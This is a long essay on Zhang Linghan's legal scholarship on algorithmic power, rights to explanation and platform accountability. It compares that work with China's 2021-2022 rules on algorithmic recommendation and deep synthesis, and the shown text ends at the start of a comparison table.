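# Zhang Linghan's scholarship on algorithm governance and platform regulation

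## Algorithms as a form of power: the papers of 2018 and 2019

Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes about algorithms, online platforms and who should be legally responsible for the effects of automated decisions on people. She is a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. *算法技术的法律规制* (Chen Zengbao and Zhang, 2024), an article on regulating algorithms written with Chen, of the Hangzhou Internet Court, lists her affiliations as the university's Institute for Data Law and the United Nations High-Level Advisory Body on AI, an expert panel that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023.

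Zhang's early work centres on algorithmic power (算法权力), the capacity to use automated decisions to direct what people see, pay, earn or may do. She published her first papers on the subject in 2018 and 2019. China did not issue its first detailed, binding regulation of algorithms until the end of 2021, so she was writing about a gap in the law.

### News, prices and work

In this literature, a platform is a company whose online service connects users with content, goods, work or each other, and that sets the terms of those connections. During the 2010s, Chinese platforms let software make many everyday decisions. Chen Canqi (2023), in *平台滥用算法权力的法律规制* (on platforms' abuse of algorithmic power), gives familiar examples: people read the news that the apps Toutiao and Douyin recommend, shop by the prices that Taobao's algorithms produce, and ride in the cars that DiDi's algorithm matches to them.

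Chen uses Uber as the example for pricing. The platform records which fares a rider accepts or refuses and uses this record to estimate the rider's own demand curve, that is, the most this person will pay. It can then charge accordingly. Chen adds that a platform may even infer that someone whose phone battery is nearly flat will accept a higher fare. Uber also manages its drivers through matching and rating algorithms, so riders and drivers both deal with a company that knows far more than they do.

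The difficulty with work is partly about legal categories. Labour law protects people who are subordinate to an employer, and lawyers test for this by looking at personal, economic and organisational dependence. Tian Silu (2022), in *技术从属性下雇主的算法权力与法律规制*, points out that these tests grew out of large-scale mechanised industry, with its assembly lines and standard tasks. They are poorly suited to couriers who take orders from an app. In the paper's title, Tian uses a further category, technical subordination, and refers to the employer's "algorithmic power" over the worker.

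None of this was political at first. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, describes two episodes that helped make it so. In 2016 a college student died after a dubious medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu's search engine. The public was outraged, and the government cracked down. Other companies, above all Toutiao, then faced accusations over medical advertising too.

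ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched Toutiao in 2012 as a news app that sends each user a personal stream of stories. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December its founder told the business magazine *Caijing* that the algorithm's only job was to match people with what interested them, vulgar or otherwise, and that the company needed no editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's flagship newspaper, responded on 23 December with an editorial arguing that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an era of algorithms. In September 2017 the paper's website ran three attacks on consecutive days. The first objected to algorithms deciding content, the second to the "information cocoon" in which readers see only views they already like, and the third to the damage done to copyright and creators.

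In December 2017 the Beijing branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later Toutiao replaced its default social-news channel with one that carried the party's narratives. In January 2018 the company held an event on making algorithms transparent, where a senior engineer explained the basics of its system. But in April the CAC still ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the founder apologised in public.

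Sheehan attributes the severity to the fact that the party had always been able to find a person responsible for putting a given story at the top of the page, and Toutiao had handed that choice to software. This left censors without a person to hold accountable. An overcharged passenger has the same problem, which the legal scholars took up.

### The argument of 2019

Sun and Xiao (2024), in *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law*, find that Chinese scholars were discussing technological power by 2007 and "digital power" in media studies in 2010, but that legal academics took up algorithmic power only in 2018. More than fifty articles on the subject have since appeared in CNKI, the main Chinese database of scholarship. Sun and Xiao place Zhang and Zheng Ge near the beginning of this literature and describe both as arguing that intelligent algorithms require new protections of rights.

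Her main statement of the idea is "The Rise, Alienation and Legal Regulation of Algorithmic Power" (算法权力的兴起、异化及法律规制). *算法透明层次论* (2023), a study of levels of algorithmic transparency, cites it to the law journal *法商研究*, 2019, issue 4, page 65. The title follows the order of the argument: algorithms acquire power, the power goes wrong, and the law regulates it.

Zhang's title refers to a rise, and any theory of that rise needs a test for when a tool becomes a power. Sun and Xiao hold that an algorithm is only technology until people apply it to relations between people. Chen draws nearly the same line, treating command over natural things as technique that becomes power once it affects the interests of other persons or organisations. By this test, the sophistication of the code hardly matters. A crude sorting program is a power if it decides which restaurants a city sees at lunchtime, while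 a more sophisticated one on an engineer's laptop is still a tool. Neither account is Zhang's, and she may have drawn the line elsewhere.

Hao Zhibin (2023), in *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制* (on the risks of administration by algorithm), quotes Zhang on the intertwining of the algorithmic power of the public and private sectors (公私部门的算法权力交织). So Zhang applied the concept of algorithmic power to governments as well as companies.

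Hao describes how such an entanglement can come about. A government that wants to automate its decisions needs platforms' systems and data. When it connects to them, it passes part of its public power to the companies, whose control of data adds to the power they already had. The state also comes to depend on technology whose errors it may not notice. Hao reports that one locality had to cancel more than a thousand traffic violations that a faulty camera system had produced. During the pandemic, a wrong location record turned a person's health code red, which barred free movement. The code stayed red after the record was corrected, so the person ended up in quarantine.

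"Alienation" (异化) is the word that needs the most care in English. It is the standard Chinese translation of Marx's term for people coming to be ruled by something they have made. Chinese legal writers also use it more loosely, for a power or technology that has departed from its proper purpose. *大数据杀熟定价算法的法律规制*, an article on platforms that use data to overcharge their regular customers, lists the alienation of algorithmic power as one cause of the practice, along with the digital divide and the opacity of the algorithms. Chen pairs the alienation of information technology with power "overstepping" its bounds. This looser sense presupposes that algorithmic power has a proper use. The complaint is about abuse, so the natural remedy is to restrain the power, much as public law restrains officials, rather than abolish it.

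Sun and Xiao associate her with the remedy of giving new rights to people subject to algorithmic power. She had worked on one such right the year before.

### The right to explanation and the other papers of 2018

A right to explanation is a person's claim to be told how an automated decision about them was reached. Zhang's paper on this right, "A Study of the Right to Explanation of Algorithms in Commercial Automated Decisions" (商业自动化决策的算法解释权研究), appeared in the third issue of a law journal in 2018. Chen cites the journal as *法律与科学*, which looks like an error for *法律科学*.

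Chen describes the paper as a study of the internal structure and application of an emerging right that serves as a remedy against algorithms. As the word "commercial" in the title indicates, the paper concerns decisions by businesses, so a driver with a wrongful traffic fine would need a different argument. Neither Chen nor Hao reports who could claim the right on Zhang's account, at what point, or how much the business had to explain. Those conditions determine how useful the right is. If everyone could claim it for every decision, companies would receive too many requests to handle or answer with boilerplate. If it covered only decisions with serious consequences, it would miss small overcharges that add up across millions of customers.

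Scholars were still working on the conditions for the right to algorithmic explanation eight years later. Yang Jianxun (2026), in *算法解释权场景化配置的公私法区分与合作*, sets different conditions for private and public settings. To claim the right against a private decision-maker, a person must have a specific legal relationship with it, and the decision must have a major effect on their interests. In the public sphere, the decision need only harm someone's basic rights, directly or indirectly. For platforms, which straddle the two, Yang starts from the private rule and then lets basic rights limit what the platform may do. Yang's scheme is not evidence of what Zhang proposed in 2018, but it shows how much a writer has to settle before the right can operate, and why the version China later enacted needs a clause-by-clause comparison.

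Two more of Zhang's 2018 papers dealt with supervising algorithms according to their risks and with responsibility for algorithms under the E-Commerce Law, which China's legislature had passed that August. Article 18 of the law requires sellers who tailor search results to a shopper's habits to offer untailored results as well. Sellers must do this even if no shopper complains, whereas a right to explanation has no effect until someone invokes it. Zhang's later accountability scheme relies much more on such duties.

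Xu Feng, at Zhang's own university, had similar ideas. In *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* (2019), Xu took automated investment advice as a test case and argued that secrecy should be the rule for algorithms and disclosure the exception. Xu thought that people who call for transparency really want a short statement of an algorithm's assumptions and limits, its logic and function, its designer, its risks and any major change to it. Xu listed the filing of algorithms, a right to explanation, audits and third-party supervision as tools that could stand in for public disclosure. Because Xu had published the proposals for filing and explanation by the end of 2019, their appearance in later regulations does not by itself show Zhang's influence.

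### Whose power is it?

The concept of algorithmic power spread before scholars agreed on what it means. Bao, Ma and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the research from a management studies perspective, report that scholars still disagree on whether an algorithm has power in itself. To work around the disagreement, they define algorithmic power by its effects, which are supervising a process, setting norms of behaviour and guiding what people think. This definition is good enough for studying couriers, but a court also needs to know who holds the power.

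Chen argues that the law should target the platform. In Chen's view, technology is neutral in itself and takes on values only when an organisation uses it. Platforms write their own judgements into code, which then acts as their agent (代理者), so a law aimed at the algorithm lets the platform, as principal, escape responsibility. Chen supports this with an analysis of the "black box", the common complaint that nobody can see how an algorithm decides. Chen attributes this opacity to three causes: companies keep secrets, laypeople cannot read code, and machine learning is to some extent opaque by nature. Only the last is a property of the technology itself. Chen holds that most of the present trouble comes from the other two, but offers no measurements to support this empirical claim.

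The better argument for Chen's position is that the power comes from the platform's hold on data and users and from its capital, as well as from technical advantage. A small company that copied the pricing algorithm would still have no power. Chen wants new rights for individuals, but puts more emphasis on special duties for "gatekeeper" platforms and on antitrust law, taking as a model the European Commission's €2.42 billion fine on Google for demoting rival shopping services in its search results.

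In the phrase that Hao quotes, the public and private sectors already hold the power and use algorithms to exercise it. On that reading, Zhang and Chen agree about companies but differ over scope. Chen's theory is of little use to a driver whom a police camera fined by mistake, because no platform need have gained from the error, while a concept that includes public agencies easily covers the case. This reading rests on one phrase, which can't support many further conclusions.

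Hao objects that the concept is unstable. Some writers say that the algorithm is itself a power, others equate algorithmic power with platform power, and others deny that algorithms are power at all, since people carry out any coercion. If the algorithm is the power, Hao asks, should the law regulate "algorithmic power", the algorithm, or power? Hao sees algorithmic power as a compound of governmental, market and technical power, and thinks the law should regulate something wider, "algorithmic *faquan*" (算法法权). *Faquan* is a term from Chinese legal theory that covers both legal powers and legal rights. Hao uses it to sort the field into three relations: between the state's power and the platform's, the state's power and the individual's rights, and the platform's power and the individual's rights.

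This is less of a break with Zhang than it sounds, because Hao presents the new concept as a way of coping with the intertwining that Zhang had described. Hao also complains that scholars have neglected the relation between platforms' power and individuals' rights. That may be fair about administrative law scholarship, but Zhang's 2018 paper on commercial decisions deals with that relation.

*数字权力的“第三领域”属性*, by Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun (2026), makes a more radical criticism. It rejects the division of the power into public and private parts, which many writers accept. *算法权力及其国家能力形塑的主体透视*, by Zhang Aijun and Sun Yuxun (2021), for instance, distinguishes the algorithmic power of the state from that of capital, with the public caught between them. Zhou and Huang, who write of "digital power" as Sun and Xiao do, place it in a "third realm" where public and private life have merged, and call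 it an "intermediate power" that belongs to neither side.

Zhou and Huang base their case on the claim that this power often has no identifiable holder. A social network's list of trending topics determines what a country talks about, yet it results from users' behaviour, the company's aims and the regulator's policies together. They also describe a housing estate where a face-recognition gate shuts out owners who are behind with their management fees, without anyone issuing an order or serving a document. They conclude that the power here lies with the technical system itself, not with the government or the property company. They add that power is much older than the modern state, so there is no reason to expect every new form of it to fit a division that arose with the state.

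They do not name Zhang as an opponent, and they cite her 2021 book in support on the technical barriers that keep ordinary people from understanding how such power works. But their objection also applies to her 2019 phrase, because the powers of two sectors can intertwine only if they are separate to begin with. They weaken the objection by admitting that "intermediate power" is a descriptive concept that so far has no direct effect on anyone's rights and duties. In the housing estate example, somebody bought the gate and decided that it should stay shut to owners with unpaid fees, and an owner who is locked out needs to know whom to sue.

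## From individual rights to platform accountability: 2020 to early 2022

From 2020, Zhang went beyond the right to explanation and wrote about duties that authorities and companies owe even when no one has complained. Her 2020 article on automated decisions and administrative due process covers the duties of authorities. In 2021 she published "Constructing Algorithmic Accountability in the Supervision of Online Platforms" (网络平台监管的算法问责制构建), an article on assessing algorithms, and a book on regulating them, *权力之治* (roughly, "Governing Power"). In a 2022 article she examined the grounds for and limits of "penetrating supervision" (穿透式监管), in which regulators look inside a platform's data and systems.

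Algorithmic accountability (算法问责) requires whoever designs and deploys an algorithm to disclose, assess and answer for its effects. The title of her main article places it within the supervision of platforms, which gives the regulator the role that the aggrieved individual had in her 2018 work. Any such scheme has to settle who is at fault when software makes the decision, what the platform must record or file beforehand, who assesses it, and what sanction follows. Her titles show her subjects but not her answers to these questions. The 2021 publication year also does not establish whether she proposed filing before the CAC issued its draft rules that August, or what she wanted platforms to file.

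Courts, legislators and other scholars were working on the same questions. Their work helps explain why a scholar who began with users' rights would turn to platforms' duties, though it can't substitute for her own scheme.

### Fault when nobody chose the item

A company is usually liable for unlawful content uploaded by a user only if it knows about the content and leaves it up. When an algorithm distributes millions of clips, it is possible that no employee has seen the one in dispute, so the company can truthfully deny knowing about it.

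ByteDance made roughly this argument in a case about *Story of Yanxi Palace*, a hit television drama. iQIYI, which held the exclusive online rights, sued because Toutiao users had cut the show into short clips and Toutiao's feed had recommended them to a very large audience. ByteDance replied that users had made and uploaded the clips and that it had only provided storage. iQIYI's warning letters did not give the addresses of particular clips, so on a strict view of notice ByteDance had a decent defence. The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing rejected this defence and awarded iQIYI 2 million yuan, including 500,000 for litigation costs.

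The director of Nankai University's Competition Law Research Center analysed the judgment in an article that CSIS, a Washington think tank, translated. Article 1197 of China's Civil Code makes a provider liable along with its user if it "knows or should know" of an infringement and fails to take necessary measures. The director reads "should know" as "should have known but did not", which means negligence rather than a presumption that the company knew. Negligence requires a duty of care, and the court found a heavier duty than usual because ByteDance recommended the clips as well as storing them. The drama's fame, the way the algorithm pushed content, the clips' popularity and user feedback all gave the company reason to look for infringement.

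The court's expectations of ByteDance matter more for algorithms in general. Even if the software couldn't identify what was in a clip, the company could have decided which material was eligible for recommendation, how the recommender worked, and when to review a clip again after it was in circulation. People at the company make these design and deployment choices, usually well before the harm, and a court can judge them without showing that anyone had watched the clip. *Algorithm Liability in Electronic Commerce Law and Its Improvement* similarly interprets the E-Commerce Law as making platforms liable for how they design, deploy and use algorithms.

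The Nankai author worries that a rule meant to restrain platforms may end up restricting their users, because a platform with a heavier duty of care needs more control over what its users do. Filters also cannot reliably distinguish a lawful adaptation from a copy, and a cautious company will block both.

The facts also supported the court's reasoning, because the clips infringed copyright and a large company owned the rights and was watching for copies. A high price, by contrast, is not unlawful content that somebody can report and have taken down.

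### An illustration: the regular customer's price

Chinese consumers already had a name for using data to charge regular customers more: 大数据杀熟, which CSIS translates as "big data swindling". Wang Ying of Renmin University, in *Shutting Algorithms into a Legal Cage* (2022), cites a November 2020 survey in which 73% of respondents opposed it. Regulators had begun to address it sector by sector. As Wang recounts, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism banned it for online travel companies in August 2020, and antitrust guidelines of February 2021 covered platforms with a dominant market position. The Personal Information Protection Law, which the legislature passed on 20 August 2021, then applied to automated decisions generally.

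An imaginary shopping platform offers the same kettle for 100 yuan to a new customer and 112 yuan to someone who has shopped there every month for three years. In this example, the answers at each step come from Chinese law and from scholars other than Zhang.

Examining the item doesn't help the regular customer. Each price is lawful on its own, so any wrong lies in the difference between them, which only the platform can see. The customer probably can't demand an explanation either, because Article 24 of the new law requires a major effect on a person's rights and interests.

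Somebody told the model to maximise revenue and let it use purchase histories. On the reasoning in the iQIYI case, the platform therefore has a poor defence if it replies, as it probably will, that nobody decided to overcharge anyone and that the model learned by itself that regulars seldom compare prices. Guodong Du adds in *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (China Justice Observer, 2021) that the law rules out the plea that technology is neutral, because Article 24 requires the company to ensure fair results and forbids unreasonable differences in price. The platform could still argue that its price difference is reasonable, since a voucher for first-time buyers would produce the same gap and plenty of shoppers would see nothing wrong with it.

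Much therefore depends on what the platform wrote down beforehand. Article 55 requires a company to conduct an assessment before it uses personal information for automated decisions, and to keep a record of the processing. The assessment must cover whether the purpose and method are lawful and necessary, how far the processing affects people's rights, and whether the safeguards match the risk. For the kettle, a useful record would name the model's objective, its inputs and the tests that staff ran before launch. If it lists purchase history as an input but includes no test of what happens to loyal customers, an investigator already has most of the evidence of negligence. Filing the record with a regulator also prevents the company from quietly rewriting it after a scandal.

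Under Article 55, though, the company assesses itself. Du points out that the law does not specify what triggers an assessment or whether the public will see the report. An outside assessor could do better by comparing the prices shown to two test accounts that differ only in their purchase histories. Any difference in price would be due to those histories. Computer scientists call this kind of test a counterfactual explanation, and it does not require reading the code.

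The sanction is the least settled step. Du finds the law unclear on how a platform should pay for the damage its automated decisions cause. Few customers will sue over 12 yuan, so the sanctions that fit are an order to change the model, refunds, and a fine large enough to cancel the profit. In *算法透明层次论*, An Jincheng proposes a harsher sanction for a company that fails to tell customers about its algorithm and the risks. An would treat this as a failure to warn, and so as a product defect, which would make the company liable without proof of fault. The company would also owe punitive damages if it had known of the danger. An's example is Tesla's one-pedal driving mode, where the harm is a crash, and product liability fits that case better than a dispute over the price of a kettle.

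### Disclosure beforehand or liability afterwards

The main objection to these paperwork requirements came from Shen Weiwei, at Zhang's own university. In *算法透明原则的迷思* (2019), Shen argued that lawyers expect far too much of transparency, which Shen defines narrowly as a duty to disclose the elements of an algorithm, including its source code, before any harm occurs. Shen preferred accountability after harm has occurred. The article appeared two years before Zhang's on accountability, so it isn't a reply to her, but its argument applies directly to her preference for duties imposed beforehand.

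Shen and An, who also teaches there, both cite her 2019 article on algorithmic power. Shen lists it among works on the principle of transparency, while An cites it for the early doubt that anyone could make machine learning transparent at all. The two uses are compatible, since a writer can want transparency and still think it hard to achieve.

Shen argues in part that disclosure does harm. Google once published the criteria behind PageRank, its early method for ranking web pages. Content farms and phishing sites used them to rank higher, and Google gradually closed the system, which improved search for everyone else. An airport that published its rule for selecting passengers for extra checks would help terrorists avoid them. Lenders can cite their customers' privacy and their own trade secrets as reasons not to disclose. Shen allows exceptions, such as voting machines, because voters can't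 change the count by reading the code.

Shen also argues that disclosure often explains nothing. Judges can't read code. Engineers can't always predict how the modules of a large system will interact, and a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone studies it. The engineers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, were mediocre players and could not explain each of its moves. Companies can hide the important part among thousands of irrelevant pages. Experts may also read a program without finding its faults, as with the Heartbleed security flaw, which went unnoticed in open-source code for two years.

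Shen holds up American file-sharing law as a better approach. In early cases, judges considered whether a network ran through a central server. By the *Grokster* case of 2005, they had dropped that distinction and asked whether the company was responsible for its users' infringement, which didn't require a deep understanding of the protocol. Shen also argues that prevention makes sense when it costs less than the harm. With machine learning, prevention is expensive and may not work, whereas conduct and consequences are easier to establish once something has gone wrong.

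That is true of a plane crash but much less true of the kettle, because the regular customer never learns that anything has happened. An investigator who does suspect something needs a record from the time to find out which version of the model was running that week. Shen's own evidence supports this. Shen cites seven principles that the Association for Computing Machinery, the American professional body, published in 2017, and counts most of them as regulation after the event. One of them is that models, algorithms, data and decisions should be recorded so that a regulator or third party can audit them. Although the audit comes afterwards, the company has to start keeping the records before anyone knows there will be one.

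An replies that people also need transparency for its own sake, though An concedes that some other tool might replace it if it served only to prove liability or improve software. If a bank's software rejects a borrower and nobody explains the criteria, the borrower can't learn what to change or know whether the bank treated the application fairly. Transparency also makes the people behind the algorithm behave better, because they think others are watching.

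An's best evidence for this is the food delivery company Meituan. A 2020 article, "Delivery Riders, Stuck in the System", described how delivery algorithms were leading to traffic accidents among couriers. An thinks a legal claim over the algorithm would have had difficulty meeting the conditions for liability, but Meituan disclosed and changed it anyway to protect its public image. According to Wang, customers now saw a flexible period instead of a single predicted delivery time. The episode shows that publicity can work where liability would have failed, but it is weaker support for a legal duty to disclose, because Meituan disclosed the algorithm only after the press had embarrassed it.

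An also thinks that Shen exaggerates the black box. Many useful models are simple enough to follow. Linear regression, which a music app might use to forecast trends, uses a method Chinese pupils learn in high school. For more complicated models, engineers can build a simple approximation and explain that. An is somewhat optimistic here, since an approximation that is accurate on average may be wrong about the decision in dispute.

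Shen and An even draw opposite lessons from the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Shen takes them as proof that transparency can't prevent an algorithm from failing. An points out that the pilots' manual did not mention the automatic system that caused the crashes. An's argument is stronger, because the crashes can't show that transparency fails if the pilots never had it. But the pilots lacked a warning and instructions, which are very different from the source code that Shen has in mind.

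An's and Shen's practical proposals are closer than their arguments. An would only encourage companies to publish source code, and would ask those that refuse to give their reasons. But An wants a strict rule that companies and agencies must tell people when an algorithm is deciding about them. For filing, impact assessment, audits and the right to explanation, An would make the procedure compulsory but let the content vary with the technology. An compares this to a shareholder's request to inspect a company's books, which the company must answer within fifteen days, with reasons if it refuses. Shen keeps disclosure as an aid to accountability that is useful in some cases.

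Neither of them, then, would force a platform to publish its code, and both see a place for audits. A confidential filing also avoids much of the damage that worries Shen, because content farms and competitors never see it. But it doesn't address Shen's other complaint, that people who receive the information may not understand it. A regulator will learn very little from the filings if it lacks the staff to test the systems.

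Shen and An's remaining disagreement is about the purpose of disclosure. Shen values it for what it adds to a finding of responsibility, while An thinks people are owed it even if no one is found liable. Zhang's title uses Shen's preferred word, accountability, but her preference for duties imposed beforehand puts her closer to An on method.

### Limits on the regulator

Officials have to receive the filings and check the assessments, so a scheme of this kind also gives them a much better view of the platform. A company's duty to check itself can then easily be read as a regulator's power to inspect. Article 54 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires companies to audit their own compliance regularly. Du concludes from this that regulators may now examine the workings of a platform's algorithms from inside, which is close to penetrating supervision. But Article 54 places the duty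 on the company, so the regulator's power would have to come from another source.

Zhang's 2022 article covers both the grounds for penetrating supervision and its limits, so she did not think that platforms were the only party in need of restraint. The title alone doesn't show where she set those limits, but her earlier work suggests one reason for them. If the algorithmic power of the public and private sectors is intertwined, as she wrote, then a regulator with permanent access to a platform's data gains some of the power it is supposed to check. Shen's objections to publication provide further reasons, because careless officials, like careless companies, can leak trade secrets or customers' data.

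The problem is sharper when the authority itself uses the algorithm, which is the subject of her 2020 article on due process. Administrative due process lets people know what an agency is deciding, give their side and hear the reasons. Software that issues a decision in a second can skip all these steps, and publishing the code doesn't restore them. Shen gives the example of Eric Loomis, an American defendant whom the COMPAS program rated as likely to reoffend. However open the program was, Loomis could still doubt that the published rules had produced his score. Similarly, a breathalyser with faultless code can give a false reading because the sensor is old or the officer holding it is biased.

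An proposes a remedy that suits agencies better than damages would. An agency that lets an algorithm decide without telling the person makes a serious procedural error, so the person can have the decision revoked. They can then insist that an official decide, or at least that the agency use an algorithm they can understand. This would help a driver wrongly fined by software. If the police had not disclosed the software's role, the driver could get the fine cancelled without proving what was wrong with the camera.

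## The rules of 2021 and 2022 compared with her proposals

China's first rules specifically for algorithms would not help that driver. They apply to anyone who uses algorithms to provide information to users over the internet, which a police camera doesn't do. The CAC and three other government bodies signed these rules, the recommendation provisions, on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022.

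Article 2 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, in the English translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), covers online algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions. The same rules therefore govern news feeds, search engines and the systems that assign orders to couriers.

The provisions build on the Personal Information Protection Law, whose duties of assessment, fairness and explanation already applied to automated decisions. China Justice Observer notes that the law also lets people refuse to have software alone make a decision with a major effect on them.

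### Duties of companies and rights of users

Article 7 of the recommendation provisions makes the service provider responsible for the security of its algorithms. The provider must set up procedures for algorithm review, ethics review, security assessment and incident response, and employ enough specialists to run them. Article 8 requires it to check its models, data and results regularly, and bars it from building models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The ethics review was added after the public draft of August 2021, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary of March 2022.

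Wang saw the principle of algorithmic accountability in these duties. In Wang's view, the provisions went beyond the individual rights in the European Union's data protection law and addressed the risks of algorithms directly. Zhang's work had moved in the same direction between 2018 and 2021.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* (2022), which CSIS translated, the IT professional Xiong Jie points out that it is hard to tell whether a company has really checked its algorithm. If illegal content gets through, the regulator knows at once that the content review failed. But a recommender's effects appear only statistically, over a long time and across many users, so a careless review of the algorithm can look much like a thorough one.

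The provisions go into more detail about content. Companies must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy" (Article 6). They must enable staff to intervene manually, and must put material that fits those values on front pages, hot-search lists and pop-up windows (Article 11). News services need a state permit and may carry news only from state-approved organisations (Article 13). Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate hot-search lists to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Under Articles 11 and 14, platforms still direct users' attention, but the state decides where it should go.

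Article 17 gives users some control. A company must either offer a version that ignores their personal characteristics or let them switch recommendation off. It must also let them choose or delete the tags it uses to personalise what they see. Xiong found such switches on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and on Taobao, but in several major apps they took some effort to find, even for a professional looking for them. Xiong suggested that regulators might require companies to get permission before personalising anything. In May 2025, after a campaign the year before, the CAC was still complaining of unsatisfactory functions and poor recommended content, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025).

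Article 17 also requires providers to explain algorithms that have a major influence on users' rights and interests, and to bear liability "according to the law". It doesn't define a major influence, set a deadline or specify how much detail the provider must give, all of which affect how useful the right is. Article 16 adds a duty to tell all users the basic principles, purpose and main workings of the service. This duty is easier to enforce, but the general information it covers won't tell a particular customer why they were charged a certain price.

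Article 20 requires companies that dispatch workers to protect those workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, hours and rewards. Article 21 forbids unreasonable differences in price based on a consumer's preferences or buying habits.

If a company fails to file, to explain or to offer the switch, and no other law covers the case, regulators can warn it and order it to correct the fault. They can fine it only if it refuses or the case is serious, and the fine must be between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. A platform that charged 12 yuan extra per kettle would earn back the largest fine after about 8,300 sales. The provisions set no fine for breaches of Articles 20 and 21 and instead refer the authorities to other laws.

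### The algorithm registry

Article 24 requires a company to file with the registry if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly meaning that it can shape opinion or move people to act together. The service provider must file, not the developer of the underlying technology.

The company has ten working days from starting the service to submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. The CAC or its provincial office has thirty working days to respond. It must accept and publish the filing and issue a number if the papers are complete, and otherwise refuses and gives its reasons. The company displays the number on its website or app with a link to the public entry. It has ten working days to report any change, and twenty to cancel the filing after closing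 the service.

The online form asks for much more than Article 24 does. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes the form using screenshots from the registry's user manual. A company must name each data set it used to train the model, give its source, state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information, and upload its security self-assessment as a PDF. According to Liu Tianlong's article on the difficulties of the filing duty, *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025), the company must also identify a person responsible for the algorithm's security. Regulators therefore have someone to summon, whereas the censors had no such person when Toutiao used software to choose the news.

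The public sees very little of this. When the CAC released the first thirty filings in August 2022, most were a single page. Weibo's entry for its hot-search list described a sum of search, discussion and sharing popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could practically have guessed this. The CAC does not publish the data sets and self-assessments, and it does not appear to receive the code. Officials may struggle even with what they receive, as ByteDance's staff reportedly had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors and simplified language.

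Under the rules, an official only checks that the filing is complete. Practice changed in 2023, when chatbots spread and new measures on generative AI required their providers to file too. Sheehan reports that regulators began to accept filings only when satisfied that a model was safe enough, so a registration that companies could complete after launch came to work more like a licence. In October 2023 a standards body proposed tests that models must pass before registration. The draft required less than 4 per cent of each training data set to be objectionable and more than 90 per cent of answers to sensitive prompts to be acceptable.

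Liu Tianlong counted 940 deep synthesis products that had completed the process by April 2024, after the fifth batch. That total excludes recommendation algorithms, which are listed separately, and is more than two years old, so the registry must be considerably larger now. An April 2026 survey of China's AI rules by the law firm Han Kun still included both sets of provisions and their filing duties.

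### What does a filing mean?

Liu Tianlong objects that the legal nature of a filing is unsettled. Some scholars regard it as a licence that a service needs to enter the market, others as an official confirmation that users can rely on, and others as merely a notice to the government that leaves the company fully liable. Liu prefers a fourth view, that filing is an administrative act of record-keeping with no direct legal effect. The classification matters when someone has been harmed, because a company may want to use its filing number as a defence.

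Liu's view depends on the claim that officials review only the form of a filing. That claim fits the text of the 2021 rules but not the practice that Sheehan describes from 2023. Liu also weakens this view by recommending strict review and firm approval beforehand, which would in effect be a licence.

The objection about scope is stronger. The provisions do not define public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities, so companies have to consult a separate CAC rule on security assessments. That rule lists forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, live streams and mini-programs, along with any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions. This could cover nearly every large app, but the test has no direct connection with wages or prices. Companies have still filed some algorithms related to wages or prices. Meituan's entry, for example, describes how its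 delivery system produces four time estimates and uses the longest. But a shop's pricing model, however unfair its prices are, might escape the registry because it has no obvious effect on public opinion.

Zhang does not seem to have answered Liu directly, but two texts she co-wrote bear on the problem. Liu Tianlong cites a 2023 article by Zhang and Yu Lin on "agile governance" for the idea of a loop in which companies report difficulties and the regulator corrects its rules. Such a loop could excuse some initial vagueness if the corrections follow. The 2024 scholars' draft, which Zhang helped write, offers a more practical answer. Under its Article 53, a provider of "key AI" files within seven working days of receiving official notice that it belongs to that category, so it doesn't have to guess. The authority then has thirty working days to accept the filing or ask for more material. An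 official could still hold up a product by repeatedly asking for more material, so the question about licensing remains open.

### The deep synthesis provisions

The second set of rules, the deep synthesis provisions, concerns what most people now call generative AI. The CAC and two ministries signed the provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023. They cover the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to make or alter text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes.

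Labelling has two levels. Article 16 requires the service provider to add a technical mark that does not interfere with use to everything users generate or edit with its service, and to keep logs. If the result could mislead the public, Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label. This covers text that imitates a human writer, cloned voices, swapped faces and realistic immersive scenes. For other material, the provider only has to offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove or hide the marks. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports that four agencies later issued separate labelling measures, in force from 1 September 2025.

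When a tool edits faces or voices, Article 14 requires the company to prompt the user to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. The company does not have to obtain the consent itself or check that the user has it. A user who puts a colleague's face into a video can presumably dismiss the prompt, and the colleague may find out only after the video has spread.

These provisions also apply further up the supply chain than the rules of 2021. Technical supporters, which supply technology to a deep synthesis service, share several of the provider's duties. Both must protect training data, regularly review their algorithms, and carry out or commission a security assessment of tools that generate faces or voices, or scenes that might affect national security or the national image. Technical supporters must also file with the registry. Only the service provider must verify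 users' real identities and review their inputs and the service's outputs. App stores must check that an app has its assessment and filing before they list it.

### Where Zhang's subjects and the rules meet

The table pairs the subjects of Zhang's papers with the legal articles on the same problems. A match does not mean she proposed the same solution. Article numbers refer to the recommendation provisions unless the table names another text.

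| Zhang's subject | Matching article | Difference |
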